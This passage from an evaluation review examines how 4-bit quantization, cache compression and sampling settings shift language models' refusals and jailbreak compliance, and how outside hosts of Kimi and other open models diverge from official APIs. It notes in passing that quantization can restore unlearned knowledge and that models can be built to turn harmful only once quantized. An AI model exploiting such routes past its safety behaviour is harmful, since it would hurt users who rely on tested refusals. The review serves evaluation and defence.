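Outcomes on individual prompts changed far more than overall refusal rates did. With a supplied opening, the 4-bit copies changed the outcome on 8% to 18.5% of prompts, roughly twice as many as the 8-bit copies, whose refusal rates did not shift significantly. An auditor looking for prompts that the original refuses but a copy answers will almost always find some, even when both refuse equally often overall.

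### Why the particular rounding error matters

Quantizing a model to 4 bits might change its refusals simply because it alters the weights, in which case any alteration of the same size would have a similar effect. Kaya tested this by adding other errors of that size to the original weights.

In the first section's example, rounding the weights 0.11, −0.42 and 0.70 introduced errors of −0.01, +0.02 and 0. Reversing the signs of these errors gives weights of 0.12, −0.44 and 0.70. Shuffling the errors might give 0.13, −0.42 and 0.69. Kaya built full models with reversed errors, with shuffled errors, and with random (Gaussian) errors scaled to match the real ones. Two more models had the real errors halved and doubled.

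| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or Gaussian, mean of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error, signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real error, half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in compliance. On average, the shuffled and Gaussian errors had almost no effect. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated change, and a larger error produced a larger change.

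This pattern suggests that the error itself caused the change in compliance. A small error *E* changes compliance by roughly the sum of *g* × *E* over all the weights, where *g* is how strongly compliance responds to each weight. Reversing every sign in *E* reverses that sum, and doubling *E* doubles it. Random errors give sums that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with an average near zero. If the model had a general weakness to disturbance, the reversed and shuffled errors would push it the same way as the real one.

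The reversed-error results were not significant on their own, but each differed clearly from the result for the real 4-bit copy. The Llama result is also less clear than the averages suggest, because the six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and the three shuffled ones averaged almost half the real shift. So a random disturbance can also move refusals by several points in an unpredictable direction. Rounding a model to four bits introduces one such disturbance, and a different quantization method introduces a different one.

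Kaya's other builds fit this account. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, even though another build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points. MXFP4, which uses only 4.25 bits per weight, damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions of ordinary text more than the other formats Kaya analysed, but barely changed its behaviour after a supplied opening.

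### From random flips to a net shift

The formula from *The Vulnerability Window* in the first section treats quantization as noise that is as likely to push a close decision toward refusal as away from it. Some decisions change, but the overall refusal rate stays about the same unless the original has more close decisions on one side than the other. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a fuller account in 2026, in which a margin *m* becomes roughly *c* × *m* + *b* after quantization, with *c* usually below one. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that they found this predicted how often decisions flipped in 16 language models.

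If *m* is the lead that refusing has over complying, a negative *b* pushes every decision towards complying. When *c* is 1, the noise has a typical size of 1, and *b* is −0.5, a refusal with a lead of 1 flips about 31% of the time, and an equally close decision to comply flips about 7%. With *b* at zero, both would flip about 16% of the time.

*Sirius-Tiamat* also fitted the formula to a small model that makes decisions in a single pass. At four bits, *c* was 1.01, so margins did not shrink in proportion. They fell by about 0.4 on average and scattered by about 1.3. The fit predicted that 4.2% of decisions would flip, and 5.4% did. These decisions were not refusals, and nobody has yet estimated *b* for refusals across many builds. Doing so would directly test whether some quantization methods push models towards compliance.

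### How much weight Kaya's labels can bear

Kaya's controls are better than those in most of this literature, but the labels are weaker. The main judge was a 4-bit Qwen model, from the same family as two of the models under test. Kaya was the only human labeller, and read both replies to a prompt side by side without knowing which version wrote which. The kappa for agreement between Kaya and the judge was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.60 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B. Both Qwen values were below the minimum of 0.60 that Kaya had set in advance.

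The judge mostly erred by missing harm. It found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies after a supplied opening, while Kaya found it in 38.3%. Many replies stopped at the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and Kaya counted more of these as harmful than the judge did. With the human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2. A third grader, Llama Guard, also found a shift towards harm, so the direction looks secure, but the size is much less certain.

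The Llama result has no human labels and rests on the judge and on Llama Guard, which found a drop of 7.2 points. In the main tests, Kaya also generated only one reply per prompt, with no randomness, while most people run chat models with some.

### Why the two studies disagree about Llama

Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B had refusal rates 22.7 and 20.9 points lower than the original's. On Kaya's jailbreak prompts, the AWQ build complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. Both studies found little change with Q4_K_M.

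Kadadekar's files came from the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries, while Kaya's came from the versions of AWQ and GPTQ in mlx-lm, a library for Apple computers. If refusals depend on the exact rounding error, two AWQ files made from the same weights can behave differently. But this probably does not explain a loss of more than 20 points, because even doubling the rounding error moved Kaya's Llama model by only 17.8 points.

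The baselines may explain more. Kaya compared each build with the original running in the same software, and found no significant difference between the unquantized models in mlx-lm and llama.cpp. Kadadekar ran GGUF builds through Ollama but AWQ and GPTQ builds through their own libraries. If the unquantized baselines also ran through Ollama, the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons changed the software, and perhaps the chat template, as well as the weights. The 8.5-point rise in quality for the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B is a reason to suspect this, since rounding the weights has no obvious way to improve a model that much.

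Prompts also matter, but they don't seem to fully explain the difference in results. AdvBench requests are plainly harmful, while Kaya's jailbreak prompts disguise what they ask for. Kaya also tested undisguised harmful requests with no supplied opening. The original Llama complied with 6.4% of them, and the default 4-bit copy complied with 4.4%. This change is small and in the opposite direction from Kadadekar's, but Kaya did not test the AWQ and GPTQ builds on these requests.

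The two studies also graded different things. Kadadekar measured whether the model refused, and Kaya measured whether it provided what the user wanted. A search for typical refusal wording can count a confused reply that does neither as a lost refusal, but Kaya's judge would not count it as compliance. A build that often gave such replies would therefore look dangerous in Kadadekar's results but not in Kaya's.

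Running Kadadekar's two Llama files and the unquantized model in the same software, on both sets of prompts, could settle much of this with little work. For now, Kaya's study is the better evidence of rounding's effects. Kadadekar's may still describe what people get when they run AWQ and GPTQ files with those libraries, and a user who receives a harmful answer has little reason to care whether the weights or the template caused it.

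### The best method for one model can be the worst for another

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked two models 1,067 questions that a model might well decline, and had a larger model judge whether the replies were safe. Two less common quantization methods are QUIK, which leaves the most important values unrounded, and QUIP#, which rounds weights in groups.

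| 4-bit method | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | Mistral-7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest of the three for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five linguists also labelled the replies of four Llama versions, and their results support the judge's. They rated as safe 90.6% of the original's replies, 90.8% of the QUIK copy's and 78.8% of a 2-bit QUIP# copy's. The last figure is lower partly because 6.3% of that copy's replies were gibberish or repetition.

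Some audits find that 4-bit copies give harmful replies at almost the same rate as the original. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful prompts to six models with up to nine billion weights. The share of harmful replies from the 8-bit and 4-bit copies stayed within about three percentage points of the original's. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B gave 5.4% harmful replies, against 6.7% for the original. They reported only rates, so many individual replies could have switched from harmful to safe, or the reverse, without changing the totals much.

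Refusals can also change when a server compresses a model's cache of intermediate values but not its weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and finds no cache precision that was safe for all of them. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of HarmBench prompts before compression and 71.6% with a 3-bit cache, but only 13.4% with a 2-bit one. DeepSeek-7B's rate had already fallen from 51.9% to 32.8% at three bits. The overall rate can also hide lost refusals. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.6% of the prompts, up from 65.3%, yet it answered 12% of those it had previously refused.

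### Sampling settings can matter more than rounding

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect of AWQ on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used unusual sampling settings, a known way to get chat models to answer harmful requests. The 4-bit AWQ copy gave harmful answers more often than the original at each of six settings, by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points. At the setting with the largest gap, the rate was 25.1% for the original and 42.4% for the copy.

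Their discussion also compares the 42.4% with the original's rate of 0.3%, but that rate comes from ordinary sampling, so most of the apparent jump is due to the attack.

Even the 17.3-point difference may not be mainly due to rounding. At the same setting, an 8-bit AWQ copy gave harmful answers 39.1% of the time, 14 points more than the original. Over the same range of values, 8-bit rounding steps are 17 times smaller than 4-bit steps. If the effect grew with the size of the error, as it did in Kaya's tests, the 8-bit copy's rate should have risen by only about one point. Other studies also found much smaller changes at eight bits, so another difference between the original and the AWQ copies, such as the software, seems likely to have contributed.

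Prasad and Pal (2026) varied precision and temperature together in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They found that temperature was the larger risk, with up to 53.0% of safety decisions flipping, and that the two effects did not compound. They considered 8-bit and 4-bit copies reasonable for models with strong safety training.

Kaya's sampled runs fit with this. With ordinary randomness, the original Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy differed on 19.4% of prompts, hardly more than the 18.9% on which two runs of the original differed. If an evaluator tests the original without randomness but users run a 4-bit copy at a high temperature, the change in temperature may well matter more than the quantization.

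### Rounding can restore what an edit removed

*Unlearning* methods edit a trained model to remove particular knowledge while leaving its other abilities intact. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantizing an edited model can restore much of that knowledge. In its main example, the edited model seemed to have forgotten the material at full precision, but its retention rose to about 89% after quantization.

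This happens because unlearning methods keep their edits small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose an edit moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. If 4-bit quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the edit is lost. If weights are spread evenly between the steps, an edit of 0.02 changes the rounded value only one time in five. At 8 bits, the steps over the same range are about 0.006, so the edit always changes the rounded value. An unlearned model can therefore pass a test at 16 bits and probably at 8 bits, but fail at 4.

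Rounding could also undo some of a weight edit that removes refusals, but there was little sign of this when Prosvirnin and colleagues tested an abliterated version of Qwen3-4B. At four bits, its share of harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of about nine prompts out of 313, which could be chance. No ordinary refusals came back. Whether rounding undoes an edit probably depends on how large the edit was.

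The previous section's conclusion that the original's score is a reasonable estimate of the most a copy can do doesn't hold for models that have undergone unlearning. If a developer relies on unlearning to remove dangerous biological knowledge, an evaluator should test both the release and its 4-bit copies for that knowledge. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately produce a model that shows no harmful behavior when tested at full precision but behaves harmfully once quantized.

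### Cheap checks that miss lost refusals

A model's refusals can change with little change in its perplexity, as the previous section showed for lost vocabulary. Kaya's half-size error barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, but the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports a more worrying case, in which Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

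Multiple-choice safety tests are no better at detecting lost refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 73.9% on the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, the same as the original. It could still recognise safe answers, but only 63.3% of its replies to open questions were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original.

Kadadekar proposes a screen based on how a model words its refusals. The screen combines four measures, such as the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening and the average length of a refusal, and compares them with the baseline's. It flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the other 35. But Kadadekar chose the measures and the cut-off using the same builds, so the screen's accuracy on new ones is unknown. The screen also requires the build's replies to harmful prompts, and anyone who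 has those could count the refusals directly.

Other researchers have looked for warning signs inside the network, to avoid generating and grading replies. Refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the network's activity. This direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's in every AWQ and GPTQ build that Kadadekar examined, even in those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far each build moved a model along the direction and found similar movements whether or not the build's behaviour had changed.

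Prosvirnin and colleagues measure which words a model is ready to produce just before it replies, and whether words about danger are more common after harmful prompts than after harmless ones. When Qwen3-1.7B was quantized to four bits, the separation between the two kinds of prompt weakened from 0.895 to about 0.854, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, the model's share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The researchers see the internal change as a possible early warning, but on this evidence it could equally be a false alarm.

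Direct tests already require fairly little time or data. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* offers a 35-minute test for compressed caches. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* describes a 20-prompt diagnostic for the same problem, which sorts models by how the cache damage affects refusals. Twenty prompts may be enough to find a severe failure, but not to show that a quantized copy's refusals match the original's.

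### Repairs produce another build to test

Several researchers have tried to restore lost refusals. Chen and colleagues retrained the weights that seem most important for safety, treating the original's reply to a prompt as better than the quantized copy's. In one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of GPU time. They also tried keeping those weights at 16 bits without retraining. At the sampling setting where AWQ had raised the rate of harmful answers from 25.1% to 42.4%, this brought it back to 25.0%.

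Chen and colleagues also show that the data used during quantization can do more harm than the rounding. Some methods train the model on examples as they compress it. With AQLM, one such method, the attack success rate was 18.5% when the examples were harmless and 77.4% when they were harmful. A user who knows the method and the number of bits may therefore still need to know what data the uploader used.

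*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also identifies the most important weights, and tests the result in Korean and Arabic as well as English. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, instead projects the quantized weights back towards a region associated with safe behaviour. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports recovering up to 97% of the refusals lost to cache compression, without retraining.

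Quantization can make a model safer than the one it came from. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) quantized copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat that refused harmful requests less often after further training on data containing harmful examples. They chose the 8-bit quantization settings to make the network's internal activity differ more between harmful and harmless requests. When 5% of the training examples had been harmful, the rate of harmful replies fell from 40.4% to 7.9%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than a percentage point.

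A repair can lower the rate of harmful replies without restoring the original's behaviour. Kaya's 4-bit Llama also complied with fewer jailbreaks, partly by refusing more harmless requests. A repaired copy, like any other build, therefore needs to be compared with its original on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

### Frontier models and agents

The models in these tests are much smaller than the ones that government institutes evaluate. The largest model tested with quantized weights has nine billion parameters and the largest tested with a quantized cache has 72 billion, while R1 has 671 billion. None of these studies compares refusals in R1, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2 with those in a quantized copy on the same prompts. Larger models lose less ability when quantized, and their refusals may hold up better too. But in Kaya's tests, the model that lost the least predictive ability at four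 bits, Llama-3.2-3B, had the larger shift on jailbreak prompts, so retained ability is a poor guide to whether refusals survive quantization.

The studies also test how models reply to prompts rather than how agents behave. CAISI measured how often agents built on R1-0528 followed planted instructions, and a comparable test of a 4-bit copy would show whether that result carries over. Agents could be more sensitive to quantization because they make many decisions in sequence. If a copy had a 2% chance of deciding differently at each of 20 steps, about a third of its runs would include at least one different decision.

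Such a test would have to be fairly large. If churn were 18%, as Kaya found in two of the 4-bit copies, and the two refusal rates were in fact equal, an evaluator would need about 620 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within five points of each other, and about 3,900 to show that they are within two. That is affordable for single replies but could be expensive for agents. The Japanese institute spent roughly $17 per task running GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and at that rate 620 tasks would cost more than $10,000 for each version of the model.

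## Do outside hosts serve the model that was tested?

A host's customer sees only the replies, whereas someone who runs a quantized copy at home at least knows which file it is. The host chooses the weights file, the engine, the template, the reply limit and any filters. The most detailed public comparison of hosts comes from Moonshot, whose users complained about the tool calls that its Kimi K2 models made on other companies' servers.

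### Comparing each host with the official API

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 requests, each containing a conversation and a list of tools that the model may call, and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. Moonshot has published half of the requests so that hosts and customers can repeat the comparison. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, part of the documentation for an evaluation toolkit, reproduces one of these requests, a conversation about AI-generated wallpaper in which the model could search the web or fetch a page. The official API did neither, so a host whose model searches the web at that point loses marks, even if the search would have helped.

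Moonshot reports two measures. *Trigger F1* compares only whether the host's and the official API's replies to the same request end in a tool call. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls made on requests where the official API also made one, and recall is the share of the official API's tool calls made on requests where the host also made one. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the declared format. Neither measures whether the tool calls were useful.

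Moonshot published results for two models, both dated November 15, 2025. On K2-0905, the official API made 1,274 tool calls and the host Nebius made 644. Nebius had an F1 of 50.6%, so both services called a tool in about 0.506 × (1,274 + 644) / 2 = 485 of the same cases. The official API therefore called a tool in 75% of the cases where Nebius did (485 of 644, the precision), but Nebius called one in only 38% of the cases where the official API did (485 of 1,274, the recall).

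The same arithmetic works for the other three hosts that fell below Moonshot's pass marks:

| Model and host | Tool calls | Shared with official API | Precision | Recall | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-0905, Nebius | 644 | about 485 | 75% | 38% | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| K2-0905, Groq | 1,042 | about 805 | 77% | 63% | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Novita | 1,778 | about 1,349 | 76% | 69% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
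| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | about 1,912 | 52% | 98% | 68.1% | 83.0% |

Chutes, unlike Nebius, called tools too often. On K2 Thinking, the official API made 1,958 tool calls and Chutes made 3,657, or one on 91% of requests. A host that called a tool on every request would score 65.7%, so Chutes, at 68.1%, barely distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that didn't.

When Groq hosted K2-0905, all of the model's tool calls had a valid format, but there were too few of them to meet the F1 standard. Together met that standard, but 355 of its 1,266 calls had an invalid format, for a schema accuracy of 72.0%. A customer who checked only F1 or only schema accuracy would have approved one of these hosts.

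Invalid calls matter most to people who run agents. If each call had a 72% chance of being valid, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be valid about 4% of the time. At SiliconFlow's 99.8%, all ten would be valid 98% of the time. The practical difference is probably smaller, since invalid calls tend to cluster in certain kinds of conversation and many agents retry after an error.

### The official API also disagrees with itself

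Moonshot ran its own API several times to see how much F1 varied. F1 averaged 84% on K2-0905, with a low of 82.7%, and 76% on K2 Thinking, with a low of 75.8%. Moonshot then set the pass marks at 80% for K2-0905 and 73% for K2 Thinking.

If two runs of K2-0905 each make 1,274 calls and have an F1 of 84%, they differ on whether to call a tool in roughly 10% of the 4,000 requests. For K2 Thinking, the equivalent figure is 23.5%. A higher figure is expected for K2 Thinking because Moonshot ran it at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for K2-0905, and because a long chain of reasoning gives randomness more chances to change the outcome.

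Nebius, serving K2-0905, disagreed with the official API on 23.7% of requests, more than twice the rate of disagreement between repeat runs of that model. The same figure would be ordinary for K2 Thinking, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without repeat runs of the same model.

The pass marks are four and three points below the official API's average. Both equivalence margins are wider than the spread of the API's repeat runs, so a host with a small but real fault can pass. Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service passed on K2-0905 while making 1,398 calls, 124 more than the standard service. Novita failed on K2 Thinking by less than a point, so a slightly wider margin would have let it pass. Moonshot's tables give F1 scores only for hosts that failed, so a customer can't tell a passing host at 80% from one at 84%.

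A host's result on one model did not reliably predict its result on the other. DeepInfra's schema accuracy fell from 100% on K2-0905 to 86.9% on K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud's rose from 72.4% to 95.7%. Chutes made 1,271 calls on K2-0905, almost exactly as many as the official API, but on K2 Thinking it made nearly twice as many as the official API.

### From 218 valid calls to 1,007

A host can load the right weights and still get results like Nebius's or worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a contributor running a downloaded copy of K2-0905 on vLLM, an open-source engine, and putting it through Moonshot's test. The copy made 248 calls, 218 of them valid, while the official API at that time had made 1,286, all valid. The contributor traced the losses to three faults outside the weights.

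The most damaging one involved the chat template. A prompt for K2 should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker if the engine passes it an option, but Moonshot's code didn't name that option among those it accepts. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only named options, so it silently dropped this one. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and K2 continued with plain text instead of beginning a reply. The contributor found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface, which fixed most of the failures.

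Another fault appeared only in conversations that already contained tool calls. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. Moonshot's template was written for text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt.

The last fault was in vLLM's parser. K2 labels each tool call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If the earlier conversation came from another system and used a shorter form, such as "search:0", K2 sometimes copied it. The parser discarded the whole call if the identifier had no full stop. Moonshot's own API avoids the problem by renaming the old identifiers before the model receives them.

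Moonshot corrected the template files it distributes with the weights, and the contributor proposed changes to vLLM. In the next run, 1,007 of K2-0905's 1,325 calls were valid, and its F1 was 83.6%.

Two people running identical K2-0905 weights could therefore have got 218 and 1,007 valid calls, depending on when they downloaded the template. A GPQA check like CAISI's might have exposed the missing marker, but not the other two faults, which appear only when the conversation already contains tool calls.

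### What the official API adds to the weights

After the repair, vLLM's F1 against the official API was almost the same as the official API's average F1 against itself. This is good evidence that the weights Moonshot published have the same tendency to call a tool in a given situation as the weights it serves.

However, schema accuracy was 76% for vLLM and 100% for the official API. Many of the invalid calls were to tools, such as an image generator, that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. The official API uses a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model generate only tokens that can lead to a call to a declared tool. vLLM had no equivalent, though Moonshot was working with its developers to add one.

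The perfect score thus depends on Moonshot's service as well as the weights. If an evaluator downloads K2-0905 and runs it on plain vLLM, the model sometimes calls nonexistent tools, a problem that customers of the official API never encounter.

Moonshot's tables also suggest that schema accuracy depends mainly on software. They list the engines vLLM and SGLang alongside the commercial hosts, and several hosts scored almost the same as one of the engines. On K2 Thinking, SGLang scored 95.5%, close to AtlasCloud (95.7%) and GMICloud (96.0%), while vLLM scored 87.2%, close to Parasail (87.1%) and DeepInfra (86.9%). On K2-0905, SGLang scored 73.1%, and four hosts scored between 72.0% and 72.9%. The tables don't identify the hosts' engines, but the simplest explanation is that these companies ran one of the two engines with few changes. A schema accuracy of 72% is therefore little reason to suspect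 a host of quantizing the model.

Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* gives a host's view of the same problem for a later model, Kimi K2.5. It lists the difference between the chat template on Hugging Face and the one in the developer's own API as one of the things that can reduce quality. A host that follows the published files exactly may therefore still not match the developer's API, which customers compare it with.

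Moonshot also has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It sells the reference service, and it chose the measures and set the pass marks. Its newsletter, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, presents the results as a way to choose a provider and links to Moonshot's API. When the tests began, the reference service also used an Enforcer that outside hosts could not download.

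Still, four outside hosts had a schema accuracy of 100% on K2-0905 and met the F1 standard, which suggests that Moonshot did not design the test to make rivals look bad. Moonshot also advises hosts to fix the faults by using corrected versions of the files, renaming old identifiers and constraining the output to the declared format. The tests seem a fair way to find broken deployments, but a host that differs from Moonshot's API is not necessarily further from the published weights than the API is.

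### Six checks for later Kimi models

Testing tool calls reveals only some faults. Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had kept reporting strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, and that many of these came from wrong decoding settings. Moonshot then found large differences between its own API and outside ones on another benchmark, and further testing showed that they were widespread.

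| Check | What the host's deployment must do | Faults it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Accept or reject particular settings | Decoding settings that the host fails to enforce |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a five-minute test | Broken image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition problems at great length | Cache bugs and quantization damage |
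| Tool calls | Repeat the K2 test of F1 and schema accuracy | Template and parser faults |
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software as an agent | Errors that build up over a whole task |

In thinking mode, Moonshot's API now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely next tokens, those making up the last 5% of probability. It also checks that customers send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. Two of the three settings that the Japanese institute changed for GLM-5.3 concerned sending earlier reasoning back.

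EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes the settings check, which sends a prompt for the single reply "OK" and varies one setting at a time. To pass, a host must accept the standard value for each of five settings and return an error for a wrong one. A host that accepts wrong values fails, even though customers who leave the settings alone would get normal answers.

The AIME check is far more sensitive than a single pass through the same 30 problems. Moonshot collects 32 answers to each problem, or 960 in all, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Answers from its own API were 98.4% correct. That score would vary by about 0.4 points between runs by chance, so a fault that lowered it by two points should be detectable.

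The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is reasonable for a host launching a new model, but few customers could afford it, and a host is unlikely to repeat it after every software update. Outsiders can't run all of it, because Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench part, which depends on a special test environment. Moonshot promised to maintain a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own API.

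### How two hosts prepared Kimi K3

Moonshot gave some hosts early access to Kimi K3 so that they could test their servers before the weights became public. The cloud company DigitalOcean reports that its deployment initially failed 30 of the verifier's tests, 26 of them for the same reason. Moonshot lets K3's customers add new tools partway through a conversation, and DigitalOcean had not built this feature. Its software passed the field containing the new tools to vLLM, which ignored it, so the model could not call those tools and the customer received no error message.

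A customer whose agent declared all its tools at the start would have noticed no problem. A count of failures can therefore make a deployment look much worse than most customers would find it. The verifier tests both compatibility with Moonshot's API and fidelity to the weights, and most of the failures here were compatibility failures.

DigitalOcean also noticed, but rejected, an easy way to cheat. When K3 was free to decide whether to call a tool, it sometimes produced malformed calls, because vLLM enforced the format only for tools described in a particular strict style. vLLM always enforces the format when a request requires a tool call, so DigitalOcean could have changed every request to require one. This would have raised its score, because no case in that dataset called for declining to use a tool, but it would have led to needless calls in real conversations. The K2 test would have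 revealed the problem, since its F1 measure penalises unnecessary calls.

Another failure occurred because the rules changed. DigitalOcean rejected any temperature other than 1.0, much as the K2 settings check requires, but for K3, Moonshot wants hosts to accept any temperature from 0 to 1 and then sample at 1.0 regardless. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers will therefore get randomly sampled answers, without any warning.

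Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* argues that people are too quick to blame quantization. In Baseten's experience, most quality problems come from the software that prepares the prompt and interprets the output. Hosts have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and they are more likely to write about a bug they fixed than about a decision to save money. But the causes documented for vLLM and DigitalOcean all fit Baseten's explanation.

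Baseten also mentions that hosts often start by converting a new model's weights to NVFP4, a 4-bit format that suits recent NVIDIA hardware. This produces a new quantized build that customers may not know about. Hosts had much less reason to convert K3, because Moonshot AI trained it to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. Baseten used the weights as released.

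### What independent tests found

Andon Labs tested K2 Thinking on Vending-Bench, its long simulation of a vending business, first through an outside host and then through Moonshot's API. AIToolly's *Kimi K2 Thinking Achieves Top Performance on Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that the switch significantly raised the model's average net worth and made it the best open model on the benchmark. Aigazine describes a chart in which the run on Moonshot's API also finishes above the human baseline. Small differences in tool calls may add up to a large difference in results over a simulated year. But the comparison covered only one outside host, and a business simulation can vary a lot from run to run, so this is weak evidence about hosts in general.

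Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, ran a broader comparison in August 2025. It tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 problems 32 times on each host. Willison (2025) reproduced the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts and vLLM scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

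CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its result is the clearest sign of a loss that fixing a bug would not repair. Azure's loss came from a software fault. Customers could ask gpt-oss-120b for low, medium or high reasoning effort, but Azure ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the request and always used medium. Microsoft corrected this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. Groq's also rose to 93.3%, from 86.7%, while Amazon's fell slightly to 80.0%. The ignored setting had lowered Azure's score by 13 points, compared with the 2 points that R1 lost on the previous year's AIME when quantized to four bits.

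A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which expresses each host's score as a percentage of a reference score. Artificial Analysis gets the reference score by running the developer's official weights on its own servers at the recommended precision, so the score doesn't depend on the service of a company that competes with the hosts.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests:

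- 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, run ten times
- 25 questions about long documents, run 25 times

The tests produce 4,625 answers for each host. The long-document test alone uses more than 60 million tokens of input. Artificial Analysis considers a host equal to the reference if the 95% confidence interval for its score includes 100%.

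| Model | Hosts with a score | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | DeepInfra 73%, Scaleway 75% | FriendliAI, Fireworks and Nebius 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | Google Vertex 78%, Together AI 81% | Amazon Bedrock 104% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | Databricks 95%, DigitalOcean and Fireworks 97% | Parasail and Together AI 101% |

The GLM-5.2 row, from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, is the most relevant to official evaluations. Nine of the 11 hosts scored 93% or more, so CAISI's results on ability are probably a reasonable guide to most hosts, but they would overstate the ability of the model that DeepInfra and Scaleway customers get. Britain's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on services other than the developers' own. The choice of host probably mattered less for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because most of that model's hosts matched the reference.

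Neither precision nor price reliably predicts which hosts will score poorly. Among the hosts of GLM-5.2 that Artificial Analysis labels as using 4-bit weights, DeepInfra scored 73%, Parasail 98% and Nebius 100%. Scaleway scored nearly the same as DeepInfra, though Scaleway was the most expensive host and DeepInfra was one of the cheapest.

For GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis singles out the problem of low limits on reply length, which cut the model off before it finishes reasoning. The hosts with the lowest limits got half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. The combined index makes such a failure look smaller, because a host that got half the reference score on that test and matched it on the other two would still have an index of 83%.

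For gpt-oss-120b, hosts differed mainly in how they handled tool calls. Some hosts got 22% of the tool-calling tasks right, compared with 37% for the reference. Others produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested effort, as Azure had a year earlier. Across both models, the lowest-scoring hosts wrote about half as many tokens as the reference.

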